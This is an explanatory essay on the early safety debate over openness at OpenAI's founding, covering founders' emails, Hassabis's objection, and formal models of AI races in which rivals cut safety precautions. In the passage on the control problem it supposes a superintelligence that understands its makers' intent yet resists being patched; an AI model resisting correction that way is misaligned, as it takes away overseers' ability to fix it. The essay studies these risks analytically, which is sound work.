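# The early safety arguments against fully open AI at OpenAI's founding, 2015 to 2016, and what became of them

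## OpenAI's launch in December 2015 and the founders' case for openness

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory. Its founders promised to publish their research and argued publicly that artificial intelligence would be safer if many people had it than if one company did. Within weeks, people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI replied that full openness could make those dangers worse. They argued that it would give unfinished systems to the least careful developers and leave careful ones no time to stop and test. Openness in this debate mostly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific findings promptly and freely. OpenAI later gave up much of that practice, while other developers began to release powerful systems for anyone to download, so the early arguments can now be compared with what happened.

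### The announcement

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, during the Neural Information Processing Systems meeting in Montreal, the field's biggest technical conference. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement. Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the research director, came from Google and was already well known for his work on deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Seven other researchers and engineers made up the rest of the founding team. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups.

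In that post, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without having to earn a return for anyone. Altman planned to make OpenAI a non-profit, but Musk had doubts. In November 2015, Musk suggested that an ordinary corporation with a non-profit beside it would probably work better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published.

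The donors included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The figure was that large partly for appearances. In an email released through a later lawsuit and collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever the others did not give. According to Michigan Public (2026), he gave $38 million over several years.

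The founders said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, share any patents with the world, and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. They promised no more than this, and the commitment was weaker than its reputation suggests because it did not require researchers to publish.

OpenAI's legal papers made even weaker commitments to openness. In its certificate of incorporation, dated three days before the launch and attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the State of California, OpenAI said it would seek to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Its 2016 application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press described in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, went further. In it, OpenAI told the tax authority that it would regularly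 release its results and share its software under open-source licences, and that it meant to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

OpenAI's launch post originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that wording on the day, and it also appears in the BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI*. The version on OpenAI's website today ends the phrase at "as possible". Neither of the draft openings that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December contains "safely", so the word was added in the last three days before the launch and later removed. It was the post's only hint that safety might limit how widely OpenAI spread its technology, a limit the founders discussed more freely in private.

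The question of whether all this amounted to a binding promise later went to court. In a 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk, who had left in 2018, described OpenAI as a company "created as an open source" counterweight to Google, and he sued over what it had become. A California jury rejected his claims in May 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors found he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits.

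### Papers, code and weights

Sharing AI can mean publishing a research paper, code or weights, and much of the later confusion about this debate comes from treating these as the same. A paper describes a method, but a reader who wants to use it must still write the program, gather the data and pay for the computing. Published code saves the reader most of the programming, but not the data gathering or the computing. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them in today's large systems, that training sets in a neural network and that store what it has learned. Anyone who downloads them can run or alter the finished system on their own machine without paying to train it.

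People now call a system released in that last way an open-weight model. A closed model is one that its developer keeps on its own servers and offers only through a product or a programming interface. The difference affects whether the developer can detect misuse. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers abusing its models. It pointed out that they could not have done so if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where the developer could not monitor them.

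Nobody at the launch drew this distinction. The post covers papers, blog posts, code and patents but doesn't mention trained models. The dispute that followed was mostly about findings and code, though the participants were not careful to separate them. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the long reply Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, a reckless developer downloads "the plans" for an AI in one passage and "the program" in another. Altman also spoke more broadly than his colleagues had written.

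Publishing papers and code was not unusual in 2015. Higginbotham (2015) noted in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that much AI research took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities close to them, and that these groups often shared it in papers. They had also begun to give away tools. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the launch alongside the recent releases of Google's TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, and Facebook's design for a server called Big Sur. OpenAI added the claim that commercial interest guided what researchers worked on at the big companies, whereas a non-profit would have no shareholders to please.

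In practice, OpenAI's early sharing looked much like that of other AI researchers. In a later statement of its mission, when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI listed papers at the main machine-learning conferences, open-source software tools and blog posts. This ordinary academic practice would have caused little argument on its own. The argument started because the founders also claimed that sharing would make AI safer.

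### The fear of Google

The theory grew out of a worry about Google. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. Some sort of non-profit would hold the technology so that it belonged to the world, while the staff would be paid as they would be at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The two had already been discussing the subject. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls many dinners about AI in that period.

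The reasoning in that first email is about who develops AI first. It does not involve publishing, and it would apply equally well to a laboratory that kept everything secret. A month later, on 24 June, Altman gave the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. He left the question of what to release and what to hold back for later discussion. He also proposed a board of five (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz) to decide cases where it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Giving these decisions to five people was in some tension with the plan's aim of keeping power over AI from concentrating in a few hands.

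Google was a strong competitor. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* described a field dominated by internet companies with huge computing infrastructures and by a few research universities. Google also owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that Musk feared most. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", though he offered no evidence for that description in the email.

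Competition for staff also shaped how the founders talked about openness. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch post was "to attract top talent". Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and spoke of a win for humanity rather than for any company. The founders therefore had a second reason to make the public case for openness as warm and simple as they could, though this does not show that the safety argument was insincere.

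### Many AIs and "Dr. Evil"

They made that case most fully in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, published at the launch. Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." He also thought an AI tied to the will of an individual person was good. Altman contrasted AI "made freely available to everyone" with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman said that he expected it to, and that it would then be open source and usable by everyone instead of only by Google. He added that others could build on it without having to share what they made. Taken literally, this was a promise to give away a superhuman AI, which goes far beyond sharing papers and code.

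Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were "Dr. Evil" and used its work. Musk called this an excellent question and said the founders had debated it quite a bit. Altman replied that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He said the danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

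A comment under *OpenAI charter*, a later discussion thread, records two further arguments from the launch. Altman said that "security through secrecy" had seldom worked for technology, and he asked who should have AI if only one party could: Google, the American government, the Chinese government, or ISIS? Musk added that the best defence against misuse was to empower as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold "AI superpower". Altman's question is harder to answer than his point about secrecy, because a critic who wants to keep advanced AI in few hands has to say whose, and why the rest of the world should accept the choice. The secrecy argument is weaker because the critics wanted time for testing, and a secret that leaks after some years still provides that time.

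The analogy with human society depends on a condition that Altman did not state. Ordinary people can restrain a criminal because no criminal is thousands of times stronger than they are. Brockman stated the condition in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*, where he wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers. But publishing an algorithm does not by itself give people equal capabilities. Whoever owns the most computers can still do the most with it, and in 2015 that was Google. The scheme also works only if defence is about as easy as attack, which is true of only some weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the claim about many AIs in 2016.

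Reporters and academics raised concerns immediately. Gizmodo's *Musk's Plan to Save the World From Advanced AI* compared Altman's answer to arguing that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun, in a world where guns did not exist yet. The article suggested not building superintelligent AI at all, an option Altman had privately dismissed in May. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked in MIT Technology Review (2015) who gets to define a good outcome for all. He noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known libertarians whose views might not match the public's, and that things could still go wrong without a profit motive.

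### Control and speed

The Dr. Evil scenario is an example of what philosophers call the political problem, which is how to make sure that those who hold advanced AI use it for the common good. The critics cared more about the control problem, which is how to build an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The launch post touches on both in a sentence about the damage AI could do if "built or used incorrectly". Wide distribution addresses the political problem but does nothing to solve the control problem, and might make it worse.

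On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander used Google Maps to illustrate the worry about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Google Maps has a simple job, and excellent engineers have worked on it for years, yet it still occasionally tells someone to drive off a cliff, and Google then patches it. If a superintelligence had a similar flaw in its goals, it might understand that its makers had intended something different and still resist the patch. Alexander complained that both sides of the Levy interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. He thought that if anyone, even Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first one, that would be better than we had a right to expect.

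How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to superhuman AI so fast that people have little time to react. In Alexander's example, a machine as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He took the idea seriously mainly because of evolution. By his reckoning, it took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The analogy holds only as far as improving an AI resembles evolving a brain. But if a hard takeoff did happen, distributing AI widely would achieve little, because there would be hardly any time in which everyone had a useful AI and nobody had a superhuman one.

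Very little in the AI of 2015 pointed that way. In MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), a reporter who had spent the week at the Montreal conference found mostly new mathematical methods, and judged that even toddler-level intelligence would take much more than deep learning had so far delivered. The field working on the danger was also tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of two of its main institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Alexander himself granted that if AI progressed slowly from below human level to above it, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, which people could adjust until they cooperated. He also granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that scenario.

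## A mathematical model of the race to build AI, 2013 to 2016

The critics' worry about careless developers rests on the claim that a team with close rivals will skip precautions it would otherwise have taken. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled this claim mathematically two years before OpenAI's launch. *Racing to the Precipice* calculates how much safety rival teams would give up to be the first to build a powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* put a version online in 2015, and Bostrom drew on it in his 2016 analysis of openness. The report is eight pages long and uses mostly simple algebra. Economists and political scientists have been extending it and disputing parts of it ever since.

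### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

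After that, only the winner affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose s = 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

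A high μ describes a technology in which skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Safety precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, because s ranges from 0 to 1. If μ is 10, capabilities range over ten points, so dropping every precaution will rarely change who wins. If μ is 0.1, the teams are so close in ability that the winner depends almost entirely on who skimps most on safety.

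Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually. One team reduces its safety slightly, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team would benefit from another cut. This is the formal meaning of a race to the bottom, though the race can end before safety reaches zero, and in some versions of the model the teams never start cutting.

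### What the teams know

How far the teams cut safety depends on what they know about capabilities. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

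If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it also wins when its own capability lies in the strip of width ε just below its best rival. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, wherever that rival is. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. The cutting stops when gain and cost are equal:

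es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, a team doesn't benefit from cutting safety even when it starts at full safety, so the teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. At full safety, a team that makes a cut of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so both teams cut. They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. Each team still wins half the time, but the winner now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so each team's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would have been better off with a binding agreement to stay at full safety.

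With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if every rival has a lower capability, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). The same balancing of gain against cost now gives

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Stronger teams are safer because they have less need to take risks to win. The danger comes from weak teams that know they are weak. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)μ^n] when μ is above it.

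With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Call this gap Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to go down to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if es is greater than Δ, and the most safety the leader can afford is

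s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) takes 30% of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The average probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. For larger μ, the term (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n] is added to this.

As μ grows, the chance of a reckless winner falls much faster with private information than with public information. With private information, a reckless winner has to be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so the chance shrinks like 1/μ^n. With public information, a reckless winner can emerge whenever two strong teams are close together, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μ.

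### A worked example

These are the probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum, e = 1.

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals'. Most of the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves, and learning about their rivals as well adds little or nothing. At μ = 1, the private and public figures are equal.

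With less enmity, private information can be riskier than public information. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0.56 with private information and 0.42 with public information. At μ = 2, public information is again riskier, as in the table, at 0.23 compared with 0.19 for private. Armstrong and colleagues point out this reversal in the body of their report, but in the abstract they write more simply that danger increases the more the teams know, which is what people tend to remember.

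Adding teams can also raise or lower the risk, depending on what the teams know and on μ. With no information or public information, another team always adds danger. In the public case, this is because a larger field leaves the leader with a smaller lead. With private information and a high μ, extra teams make the race safer, because a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

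### What follows for openness

The model does not represent publishing. "Information" in it means knowing how capable the teams are, not how to build an AI. A laboratory that publishes a paper usually shows rivals how far it has got and gives them a method they may not have had. The model covers only the first effect, because each team's capability stays fixed.

Publishing could still affect the quantities in the model. If it let every laggard catch up, Δ would shrink towards zero, and with public information the leader's safety would fall too. This is the closest the model comes to the argument that openness takes away a careful leader's chance to pause. If published code let new groups join the race, n would rise, which is usually bad.

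Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower it, along with building trust, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They advise encouraging teams to share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping private knowledge secret when either is high, though they add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. Anyone who cites the model as a case against openness must therefore also assume that the harm from smaller leads and extra teams outweighs the benefit of lower enmity, which can't be determined from the model.

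OpenAI's founders promised to share the benefits of AI as well as the research, and the two are separate in this model. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives away a share of any enormous profits. Losing the race is then less bad for the other firms, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives half its profits to causes that every firm values as much as its own earnings. Enmity of 1 then works like enmity of 0.5, and for two teams with public information and μ = 1, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42. This works without anyone publishing code, but the firms have to believe that the winner will pay, and a company with the most powerful technology in the world might be hard to take to court.

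### Luck, losers and the fear of disaster

In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) said their conclusions depended on whether the results would persist in more realistic models. Some of these results have held up better than others.

One simplification in the 2013 model is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) kept the trade-off between safety and speed but added luck. Its two competitors are states, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

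They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Learning about a rival can lead both sides to cut corners if the race is close, or to relax if it is lopsided. When a tiny lead decides the race, close races account for most of the danger. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains a team little, and public information makes the race safer than private information does. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at m = 6. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

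Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. American scientists began to conceal their results once success looked closer. This history fits the model, but it was meant to illustrate the model, not to test it.

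They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, the benefit of one side's caution depends partly on what the other side does, so both take less care. This matters for openness because once several groups can build the same system, the first group's precautions protect people only from that group's mistakes.

The outcome also depends on what the players fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence than they could gain by winning. Each state chooses whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on the model's parameters, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. For other parameter values, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

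These extra outcomes seem to depend a good deal on the all-or-nothing choice, because the 2013 model can already represent a great fear of disaster as low enmity. If losing to a rival is only a tenth as bad as a disaster, enmity (e) is 0.1, and two teams without any information take full precautions once μ reaches 0.2. That threshold doesn't apply to a country that fears its rival's victory almost as much as a disaster, because its e is close to 1.

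Recent work mostly supports the intuition that having more competitors is worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value to them of reaching AGI is negative.

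### More than one move

The most serious limitation of the 2013 model may be that each team moves only once. A team can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Learning that a rival is close can only be a reason to take fewer safety precautions, because there is no later round in which the rival could respond to restraint with restraint of its own.

*To regulate or not* (2019) was an early step beyond this. In its model, developers either accept the burden of working safely or skip it and advance faster. Those who ignore safety do better when the prize is near, but if it is far off, it is better to work safely when a rival does, even if unsafe work is hard to detect.

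Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh look more closely at what competitors can see. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, one firm's stopping leads the other to stop too, which limits how far the technology goes. If the news arrives slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues the dangerous race. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. In this model the danger comes from firms knowing too little about each other, which is close to the opposite of the 2013 result.

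Better visibility doesn't always help, however. When firms are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, faster detection makes each more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as a result, an equilibrium in which both stop early can disappear as detection gets faster, then return when it gets faster still.

Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up as they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival has time to respond. Mutual restraint survives this secrecy when the danger is very high, and fails even without secrecy when the danger is low. In between, it holds only if the delay between progress and release is short enough.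 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside the companies and report on unreleased systems. Rivals would then learn how far a company has got but not how it got there, whereas research papers rarely reveal one without the other.

All of this is theory, and there is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players compete in a short, stylised race. Its main finding, that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, fits the private-information case, in which weak teams are reckless. But the finding came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, and the players risked only their own results, not a shared disaster.

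### Sharing the research itself

A few models do let competitors share discoveries, but their results differ on whether the race becomes safer when a trailing competitor catches up. In the 2013 model with public information, a smaller gap always makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rivalry between great powers, finds an exception when the rivals are bitter enemies. In that case, a competitor fairly close behind the leader will gamble on a risky technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up completely.

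*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees to stay away from one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader must also have something to withhold, and a laboratory that publishes everything at once has nothing left to trade. The argument therefore favors selective sharing and gives little support to full openness.

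The strongest formal result in favor of openness comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the illustrative baseline, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them all best, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute numbers.

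Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes its capabilities findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so none gains by moving faster. Each laboratory's research also brings the same technology and the same danger closer for all of them, so none has a private reason to hurry. In this ideal case, they slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule.

In practice, publication falls short of that. A delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, and when a laboratory keeps research to itself, there is again a reason to race. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

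More fundamentally, this result and the 2013 one point in opposite directions because the models let teams compete in different ways. In the 2013 model, teams can't change their capability and compete by cutting safety, so perfectly equal teams are the worst case. Gan assumes that every laboratory always spends 5% of its computing power on safety and competes only on speed, so equal laboratories have nothing left to compete over. Actual developers can compete both on speed and by cutting safety. Whether full openness would ease or intensify a race therefore depends largely on whether a laboratory that has read all its rivals' work could still beat them by testing less.

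## Hassabis's objection and the founders' private answers, 2015 to 2016

OpenAI's founders expected from the beginning to withhold some of their work. In private emails, most collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, they discussed what to keep back and who should decide, while in public they spoke of making AI available to everyone. In January 2016 they also faced an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who told Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world more dangerous.

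### Altman's "second key"

Altman emailed Musk his plan for the laboratory on 24 June 2015. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and said they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. He did not suggest how to tell safe work from dangerous work, and Musk agreed to everything in the email without asking.

By October, Altman had proposed a Safety Board to act as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, according to an email described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of court exhibits. He and Musk would be its first two members and might add three more over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

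On 20 November, Altman proposed a more formal version of the idea. The laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, plus two outsiders elected by a majority of the board. Musk replied within two hours, objecting to the link with Y Combinator and to paying staff partly in its stock, but he did not mention the release rule. The rule was stricter than anything in the launch post three weeks later, which strongly encouraged researchers to publish and did not mention asking permission.

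Altman's rule was never added to OpenAI's bylaws. The eleven-page version that OpenAI filed with California, which took effect on 4 January 2016, covers meetings, officers, grants and conflicts of interest, but not the release of technology. It puts all of OpenAI's activities under the board's ultimate direction, so the board could have blocked a release it knew about. Altman's rule would have gone further by requiring researchers to ask first.

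The emails contain no reason for dropping it. It might have survived in the employment contracts, but Brockman did not mention it when he described the paperwork for new staff to Musk two days after Altman's proposal. He did list an agreement on confidential information and the ownership of inventions, so researchers were probably never free to publish whatever they liked.

Even if OpenAI had adopted the rule, it would have been a weak check, because the board whose consent it required had no outside members. The registration form from August 2017 lists three directors: the founders Musk and Altman, and Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever is not listed.

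### Hassabis writes to Musk

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. On 2 January 2016, he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket, then raised the interviews that Musk and his colleagues had been giving about OpenAI. The full text is in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents. Hassabis presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex for the more obvious ones, mentioned other important considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

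It is hard to dispute that openness fails to solve the control problem. It is less clear whether openness makes matters worse, since that depends on how fast AI improves and who uses the published work. Alexander, rather than Hassabis, argued that part of the case.

Hassabis was not a neutral adviser. OpenAI had been hiring from Google, and in a 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Hassabis and Google's two founders "did everything they could" to keep Sutskever. If a reputation for openness helped OpenAI to recruit, Hassabis had a reason to want OpenAI to be less open. But if OpenAI had published everything, DeepMind could have used its results for free. Hassabis also made the objection privately and based it on an essay by a blogger outside both laboratories. His position is a good reason to check the argument,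 but whether it is correct doesn't depend on his motives.

Musk had his own reasons to distrust Hassabis. According to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Brockman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and had opened one dinner about AI by asking whether Hassabis was evil. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of what the founders' emails said about the company "absolute rubbish". In the same statement, carried by The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), he said DeepMind had opened its labs to the founders.

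Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes after it arrived. Sutskever answered 48 minutes later, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes after that. The published thread contains no reply to Hassabis, though Musk may have answered him separately or by phone.

For two years the public did not know who had raised the objection, because OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it released the exchange in March 2024. The version in the trial exhibits names Hassabis, and The Verge lists it among those released on 1 May 2026.

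### Sutskever's answer

Sutskever's three-sentence reply contains the fullest account of OpenAI's private policy on openness in these emails. He began by restating the essay's argument. If a hard takeoff occurs, a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and OpenAI open-sources everything, then someone unscrupulous with "access to overwhelming amount of hardware" could easily build an unsafe AI, which would go through the hard takeoff.

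The danger depends on each condition. If progress were slow, other people would have time to notice the dangerous system and respond. If safe AI were as easy to build as unsafe AI, even a builder who didn't care about safety might build a safe one. If OpenAI did not share its methods, the builder would have to discover them independently. Without the hardware, the methods would be of little use.

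Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, but Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, did not dispute any of this or say how likely he thought it was. He instead described a policy that was supposed to avoid the danger.

Sutskever had also stated the objection too narrowly. He described an unscrupulous builder, but the critics worried at least as much about decent people in a hurry. In the 2013 race model, ordinary teams cut their precautions simply because they have close rivals. A policy aimed only at keeping AI from bad actors would not address that problem. Sutskever did not mention the risk that publishing could deprive a careful leading team of the time to stop and test.

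The condition about hardware deserves more attention. On 19 February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell, and that ideas mattered more than big clusters of machines. If he was right, there might already have been a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for advanced AI existed and only the ideas were missing. Publishing those ideas would then be among the most dangerous things a laboratory could do, because everyone with enough machines could use them at once.

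OpenAI soon changed its mind about hardware. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said it realised in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence would need "vast quantities of compute". That requirement makes a lone villain less plausible, but it does little to rule out a government or a large company.

### Becoming less open later

Sutskever thought that "as we get closer to building AI", it would "make sense to start being less open". There is a reasonable case for this policy. The systems of 2016 were far from human-level intelligence (Sutskever told Musk in February that they were "doing pretty badly with language"), so publishing the methods behind them probably helped a dangerous developer very little. If the most important discoveries come last, a laboratory can stop publishing late and still withhold most of them.

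But the plan requires OpenAI to know when it is getting close, which a hard takeoff would make very difficult. The policy would therefore work best if progress were gradual, when the danger Sutskever had just described is smallest. It also could not take back what OpenAI had already published, so a rival who had read every paper would start the last stage of the work with nearly everything the laboratory knew. Sutskever did not say what would show that the time had come to stop sharing, or who would decide. The bylaws that took effect two days later did not settle this either.

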